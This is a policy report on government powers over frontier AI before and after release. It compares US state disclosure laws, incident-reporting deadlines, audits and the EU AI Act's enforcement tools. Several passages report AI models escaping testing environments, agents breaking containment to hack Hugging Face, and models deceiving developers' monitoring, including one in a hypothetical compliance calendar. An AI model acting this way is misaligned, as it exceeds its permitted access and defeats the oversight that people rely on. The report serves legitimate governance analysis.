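# Government Powers over Frontier AI Before and After Deployment

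## At what points can a government act on a frontier AI model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A small number of companies build them, nearly all of them American or Chinese. One model can write software, summarise medical research and search a computer system for security holes, and some of these useful skills are also dangerous. Lawmakers worry most about rare disasters: a biological weapon made with a model's help, a very large cyberattack, or a system that its operators can no longer control. US state laws generally set the threshold for such a "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine sets of rules and proposals from American states, Europe and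 industry.

Officials can act on a model at several points in its development and use. The timing affects what they can find out about the model and how much would be lost by stopping it.

### From training to withdrawal

A frontier model starts as a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips compute for weeks or months to set the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Officials can learn how much computing power a company is using and what it plans if the law makes the company or its data-centre supplier report it. They can't learn what the finished model will be able to do, and often the company doesn't know either. They can demand a safety plan before the run begins and, in principle, forbid or cap the run. Officials can do these things only if the run is large enough to notice. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their power over advanced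 AI, warned that as training grows more efficient, it will eventually be possible to train dangerous models on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors.

Internal use comes next, and outsiders see less of it than of any other stage. The developer's staff use the model for their own coding and research, including research on its successor, sometimes without ever releasing it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased system known only as Model 2. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. A law that applies only from release does not cover such a system. Harm can also occur before release. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), a statement from Governor Gavin Newsom's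 office reprinted by Random Lengths News, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

A government could require companies to report how they use a model internally, or limit that use. Proposals that Newsom published in November 2026 would let California cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems, as the podcast host Wiblin explained in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The proposals are not yet law.

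Some developers then give a model to a few trusted partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Government officials can also be among the early users. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before public release. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework for such access. Faults found at this stage are comparatively easy to fix because few people depend on the model. But a company that volunteered for the test can still release the model over the tester's objections.

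General release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. Where the law requires approval, the company must get it before release. Afterwards, officials learn a lot quickly because the public tries things no tester thought of, but any order they give at this stage disrupts customers who have built their work around the model.

Models also keep changing after release. Developers retrain them, give them longer to reason, or connect them to email, payment systems and other software, so a test result from launch day may be a poor guide to the version in use six months later. Officials can ask for a new assessment after each significant change, but it is hard to decide which changes are significant.

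Finally, a government can force a company to withdraw a model, though companies also retire old models routinely. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline after the White House imposed export controls on them. *AI #173*, by thezvi, covered the episode as it unfolded.

### The instruments, from promises to court judgments

Governments have about ten tools they can use at these stages. The table lists them roughly from gentlest to most forceful, except for the two financial tools, which come last.

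| Instrument | What it does | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary agreement | The company promises to test, share or limit something, and breaks no law if it fails to | Any stage |
| Disclosure duty | The company must publish or file information, such as its safety framework (its written plan for limiting catastrophic risk) | Usually by release, with regular updates |
| Incident report | The company must tell an authority about a serious event, such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model, by a deadline | After the event, at whatever stage it happens |
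| Mandatory test | The company must have the model examined, sometimes by outsiders; a bad result may or may not block release | Before release, or at intervals |
| Approval | The company may not release the model until an authority permits it | Before release |
| Corrective order | An authority tells the company to fix a fault or add a safeguard while the model stays available | Usually after release |
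| Emergency order | An authority suspends or restricts the model at once because it judges severe harm to be imminent | Any stage, for a limited time |
| Recall | The company must take the model off the market | After release |
| Penalty | The company pays for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone came to harm | After the breach |
| Liability | The company answers in court for harm its model caused | After the harm |

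The U.S. federal government has mostly kept to the points at the top of this list. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed its newest arrangement, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

California's November proposals would extend much later into a model's life. They would make state-licensed auditors test models and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also let officials issue an emergency order halting a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would bind the company immediately, and the company could then ask a court to suspend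 it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The effect of any of these tools on a company's behaviour depends on the amounts and deadlines in the statute. California's existing frontier law, S.B. 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. Liability has no such ceiling, but it is slow and uncertain. CalMatters reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is now testing it in a suit that seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for cyberattacks by its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision).

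### Hosted models and open weights

An order to withdraw a model works only if somebody can carry it out. The developer of a hosted model can, because the weights stay on its servers and users send requests over the internet. It can filter or log those requests, cut off a customer, go back to an earlier version or switch the model off for everyone, so a government can affect every user by giving an order to one company.

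The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and pass it on. Retraining a finished model on new data, called fine-tuning, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A government can fine the developer and order websites to take the weights down, which may slow their spread, but it can't collect the copies people already have.

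The World Internet Conference report recommended that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and someone should keep the ability to roll them back or shut them down. Publishing a model's weights permanently removes that ability, so the last point at which officials can reliably stop an open-weight model is just before publication. A stolen copy of a hosted model is equally out of reach, which helps explain why nearly all the frameworks in the CSIS comparison require developers to protect their weights.

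### Which models and companies the rules cover

Lawmakers need a way to define which models a law covers before anyone has tested them. Many use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, because a company plans it in advance and can measure it, and more of it has generally meant a more capable model. US state laws mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations, while the European Union puts its heaviest duties on models above 10^25, a tenth as many. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two thresholds, according to CSIS.

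Compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is on Epoch's list of three, scored 137 on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally, while OpenAI's o3, which is not on the list, scored 149, according to an article by Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, that IT之家 summarised in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan's explanation is reinforcement learning, a later phase of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can greatly raise its abilities without improving the base model.

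Better methods also make a compute threshold less effective each year. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years; at the fastest, it would take under seven months to fall that far. Developers can also avoid the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, or letting a model compute for longer each time it answers a question. No current threshold counts that last kind of computing, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which concludes that training compute is still useful as a first screen but can't be used to govern what happens after training.

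When OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said the incident did not meet S.B. 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a compute threshold, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering that threshold to 10^25, IT之家 reports. A fixed compute threshold can also be too broad. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick noted that more companies may cross it as chips improve and investment grows, including some well behind the leaders.

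Revenue thresholds deal with that second problem by sparing small firms. California reserves its heavier duties for a "large frontier developer". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the definition, which covers a developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. But revenue measures the business rather than the model, so a well-funded start-up could train a dangerous model before it had sold anything.

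Spending thresholds are tied more closely to the model, but it can be unclear which costs count. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover developers that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million across their models in the previous 12 months. CSIS interprets those figures as an attempt to cover cheap but strong models such as R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 reportedly cost about $6 million, though the computing that led up to it seems to have cost much more. Whether a model exceeds a spending threshold can therefore depend on whether failed experiments are counted.

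There are ways to soften all three. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below the compute line as posing systemic risk, and the World Internet Conference report defines frontier AI by capability, without a compute figure. Lawmakers care about capability, but nobody knows which side of a capability line a model falls on until it has been built and tested, so a rule that applies from the start of training still needs a cruder measure.

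### How the powers developed

Government efforts aimed at frontier models began in July 2023, when seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary promises to the White House to test their models before release and protect the weights. That October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no power to refuse a release. Donald Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but CSIS found that most state bills still used its compute threshold as their reference point.

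California's legislature had meanwhile passed a much stronger bill, state senator Scott Wiener's *SB 1047*. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters, created a Board of Frontier Models and required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

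The state laws that followed, including S.B. 53, dropped the shutdown requirement. In an analysis covering events up to June 2026, CSIS concluded that the "kill switch" had lost traction. In November, however, Newsom's administration proposed requiring developers to show that they can shut a model down, as the vetoed bill would have, and letting state officials order a shutdown. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom has drafted legislation and wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office.

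Legislators in Sacramento, Washington and Brussels have so far given different answers to the three remaining questions: what a government may require a developer to do or reveal, when and on what evidence officials may intervene, and whether they should act before or after a model's release.

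## What do US state laws make developers disclose?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. As of early December 2026, only California's is in force. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the three laws a de facto national standard because developers release the same models nationwide (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

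### What California's S.B. 53 requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident faces no fine under this law.

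Each large developer must publish a safety framework on its website, describing how it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it treats a capability as potentially catastrophic, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the danger that a model in internal use will get around oversight. The company sets its own thresholds and mitigations, but it must comply with the framework it publishes, and a breach can bring the same penalty as a missing report. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, though the law doesn't define "material".

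Every frontier developer must also publish a report by the day it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The report can be part of a system card, the long technical document that developers often publish at launch.

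A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The law doesn't list what a summary must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose what the model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards surround it, and how the company governs its use, but a company could meet the statute by disclosing much less.

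The duty to report a "critical safety incident" applies to frontier developers of any size. The law recognises four kinds:

- access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

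The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. As worded, it does not cover the theft of a frontier model's weights if no one is hurt.

S.B. 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to retaliation,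 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection matters because officials have few other ways under S.B. 53 to find out that a company's filings are wrong.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

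### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act dates from December 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, replaced the original article with one very close to California's law. Illinois's S.B. 315 passed in May 2026, 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require a yearly independent audit of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

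| | California (S.B. 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (S.B. 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds; academic research at accredited colleges is exempt | Same thresholds |
| What is public | Safety framework; report at each release | Same, but the framework must be "in detail" | Same as California, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy |
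| What goes only to government | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Can the state block a release? | No | Not on safety grounds; $1,000 a day for operating without a filed disclosure statement | Same as New York |
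| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This requirement is a little like a licence, but neither law lets officials reject a statement because they think a model is dangerous.

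New York's new office is in the Department of Financial Services. Companies need the office's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas California lets companies decide for themselves. New York's law has no whistleblower chapter, while Illinois has one much like California's. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in release reports to be machine-readable.

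Published accounts disagree about when developers' duties under Illinois law start. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the rules on release reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection start in January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets that date only for the framework and the audit, so the other duties should start when the law takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine also says the whistleblower rules start in 2027.

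### One developer's calendar

Suppose an invented company, Larch, is based in California, earned $600 million in 2026 and plans to train a model with 2×10^26 operations. It does nothing in New York or Illinois until it releases the model there, and its revenue stays above $500 million. If the laws stay as they are, its calendar looks like this:

| Date | Event | Document and deadline | Recipient |
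| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1, 2027 | Training starts | Safety framework, at once | Public |
| May 1, 2027 | Training ends and staff start using the model | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment, by August 1 and every three months after that | California's Office of Emergency Services; from September, also the New York office and Illinois's emergency management agency |
| September 1, 2027 | Release in all three states | Release report, by the same day | Public |
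| September 1, 2027 | Release in all three states | Disclosure statements, by the same day | New York office; Illinois agency |
| October 10, 2027 | Staff discover that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system, in a way that counts as a critical safety incident | Incident reports, by October 13 | New York office; Illinois agency and attorney general |
| October 10, 2027 | The same discovery | Incident report, by October 25 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
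| November 1, 2027 | Larch rewrites its framework | New text and justification, by December 1 | Public |
| June 1, 2028 | Larch's auditor delivers the first Illinois audit | Summary and redacted report, by July 1 | Public; Illinois agency and attorney general |

The first date is debatable. S.B. 53 has no grace period, and Larch is a frontier developer from the day training starts. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so Larch's lawyers could argue that a framework has nothing to cover until the run is half finished. Larch would be safer publishing its framework when training starts.

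Larch could give the model to a testing firm in July without having to produce the release report, because sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. If Larch let a bank use the model for everyday work in July, the report would be due then. If Larch had used 9×10^25 operations in total, it wouldn't have to produce any of these documents for this model, however capable the model was.

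The public might never learn about the October incident, because California's office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, in yearly reports starting in January 2027.

### What each audience can do with the information

Researchers, journalists, customers and competitors can read the framework and the release report. They can compare these with the company's conduct, publicise any discrepancy or complain to the attorney general, but they can't collect the penalties themselves. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their laws. California's law doesn't expressly bar private suits, but only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. Employees there can sue over retaliation.

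How much these readers learn depends on how specific the documents are. Company responses to A.B. 2013, California's separate law on training data, set a discouraging precedent. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI responded with a short, high-level description, and Google with one brief statement for all its generative AI services.

State officials see the incident reports and internal-use summaries that the public doesn't. They can look for patterns across companies and pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and the attorney general can sue. But they get only summaries of the internal-use assessments, and S.B. 53 gives them no power to demand the full versions, examine the model or order a change. An official alarmed by Larch's August summary could not use this law to delay the September release.

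An outside auditor sees much more of the evidence. Illinois requires the developer to give its auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the published documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Although neither party may have a financial interest in the other and payment may not depend on the result, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

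In Illinois, the state receives less information than the auditor. The General Assembly provided for the state to get a redacted copy, not the full report that National Law Review describes. Access on request is subject to the same redactions. If a redaction hides the most serious finding, the people who could sue over it may not see it.

TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that Illinois would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reported. The objection has some merit, because the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that no standardised external audits of safety frameworks existed yet. Auditors have until 2028 to develop such standards. Vague frameworks will make auditing harder, since the auditor has to judge each company against its own framework. The NYU Stern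 Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy lobbying by the industry.

### How complete the published frameworks are

The most detailed evidence is about companies' revisions to their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

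Companies published accounts of eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and the accounts failed to identify 252 of them (64%). On a more lenient test, which gives credit for mentioning the general type of commitment, the accounts missed 118 (30%). The other four revisions were all xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 revisions, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict test, companies' accounts of their revisions left out 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to version 3.0. That revision made 86 material changes, and on the strict test Anthropic's account left out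 58. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zhu relied heavily on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks. Zhu resolved disagreements, and no second person coded independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items, their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether the company had announced a change fully or only partly. The strict rate for that sample fell from 58% to between 52% and 55%, so the main finding holds, but the exact percentage is uncertain. Counting whole sections rather than single commitments lowers the overall figure from 64% to 49%.

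These omissions don't necessarily break S.B. 53. The law requires a company to justify a material change, which it can do without listing what it altered. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show that the law made any difference. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction, and a marked-up copy would meet that requirement almost automatically.

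*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The researchers found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. xAI's Grok models exceed the compute threshold in California's disclosure law, so a company can be subject to the law and still fail an outside safety assessment.

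### Should developers write their own standard?

Critics object that these laws let each company set the standard by which the state will judge it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that S.B. 53 produces "disclosure of intent", while catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted the state's own expert report, which warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and pointed to the tobacco industry. The law may also have changed little at the leading companies. Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji said they were "basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). CSIS similarly found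 that, across the states, bills that mirrored industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed.

Self-written standards also give companies an incentive to be vague, because a breach of the framework can cost $1 million and precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A company that expects to break a promise can rewrite it first and publish the new version within 30 days. Zhu's finding that three-quarters of changes loosened commitments is consistent with this concern, although most of those commitments predate the law and companies may have had good reasons for the changes. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the reference to doubling 2020–2024 rates from its threshold for AI that speeds up research. This made the threshold vaguer, but the comparison years were also going out of date.

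Supporters reply that any technical standard written into a statute would soon be obsolete. When Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he wrote that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", as quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The best evidence for this is that S.B. 53's one fixed technical number, the 10^26 threshold, already misses most of the Claude models released in 2026. A statutory list of required tests could easily have become just as outdated. Companies can change their frameworks as fast as the models change, and S.B. 53 at least prevents a large developer from abandoning its framework altogether, as it could when frameworks were voluntary.

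The reply is convincing about capability thresholds and test methods, but several of the weaknesses have nothing to do with technology. A duty to list every change to a framework would not go out of date, and neither would a rule letting the attorney general read the unredacted audit. Lawmakers can also leave details to an agency, which can revise them faster than a legislature can. New York has done this in a limited way. Its office can add reporting and publication requirements by rule, including what companies must report after an incident, but the law does not let it decide how safe a model must be.

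## What can the European Union demand, and what can it order?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, goes well beyond the disclosure that US states require. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a frontier model and tell the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission's AI Office exercises these powers. National governments enforce other parts of the Act but have no authority over general-purpose models.

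### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that a model is capable enough to cause harm across the whole EU market. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to carry this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. There is no revenue threshold, so the rules can apply to a start-up that has sold nothing. The compute threshold probably covers many of the 2026 Claude models that California's law does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to its guidance page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission is reviewing the threshold, so it may change.

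Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, companies can know this before training ends. If Larch, the invented company from the last section, planned to sell in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission around the time training began. It could argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission would decide.

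Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing, releasing or using it
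- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how many days "undue delay" allows. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, supplies many of these details. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter writes a framework setting out levels of risk and the safeguards for each. It then examines every covered model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators. The company may go ahead with a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, which it decides itself.

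The Code is firmer about timing:

| What the company sends to the AI Office | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Its safety framework, unredacted | 5 working days after adopting it |
| A report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards | By release, or up to 15 working days later if it sends an interim report first |
| First report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
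| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| First report of a death | 10 days |
| First report of serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A theft of weights counts here even if no one is hurt, unlike in California. But the deceptive model that Larch had to report in all three US states would probably not trigger any of these deadlines unless the deception had caused one of the listed harms.

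Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta hasn't signed at all. The duties in the Act bind all of these companies, whether or not they signed, but signatories gain a ready-made way to show that they comply. Until companies can rely on a European technical standard instead, Article 55 requires those outside the Code to show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses those methods. Meta therefore keeps more freedom in how it tests its models but faces more legal uncertainty. The Commission must also take a company's Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

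### From a question to a recall

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. In its guidance on the new powers, the European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" and says it may use formal powers where they aren't sufficient.

The Commission's lowest formal step is to request information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to check compliance. In the request, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, what the company has to supply, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

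If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first showing that the company's answers fell short. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, officials can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging that would show it what they were testing. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must check their independence, including any contracts with AI developers in the previous 12 months, and the company can object to an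 appointment.

Article 93 then lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measures, although a company that refuses can be fined. First, the Commission can ask a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, but the list leaves out Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. Second, it can ask for extra safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Third, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", with no explicit requirement to evaluate the model first. A company can avoid further action by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding.

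A withdrawal under Article 93 covers only the European market, so OpenAI could stop serving a model in France and still serve it in California.

The implementing regulation also gives the Commission an emergency power to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could end in a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and Article 93 has no comparable emergency clause.

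Fines come under Article 101. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently in breaking the Act, withholding or misstating information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. The ceiling is

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, while the maximum penalty for the same company in California is $1 million per violation.

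Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal and confidential papers. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to act. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

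### Duties by release day, but no approval

None of these steps has to happen before a model goes on sale. The developer notifies the Commission, carries out its evaluations, sends in its report if it has signed the Code, and releases the model without waiting for the permission that a licensing system would require. The developer ordinarily decides whether to release a model, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

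The Act still does more before release than a law that only punishes harm. A company that skips its risk assessment is in breach on the day it releases the model, even if no one is hurt. The Commission also learns of the coming model through the notification, and could ask questions or use its interim power before launch.

The Act comes closer to requiring approval for some "high-risk" AI systems, which are products for particular sensitive uses, because an outside body must assess them before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, makes the Commission responsible for those assessments when the AI Office supervises the system. General-purpose models need no such assessment.

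### What became enforceable in August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Under Article 111(3), models already on the market when the duties began, including Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This later deadline matters less as developers replace those models.

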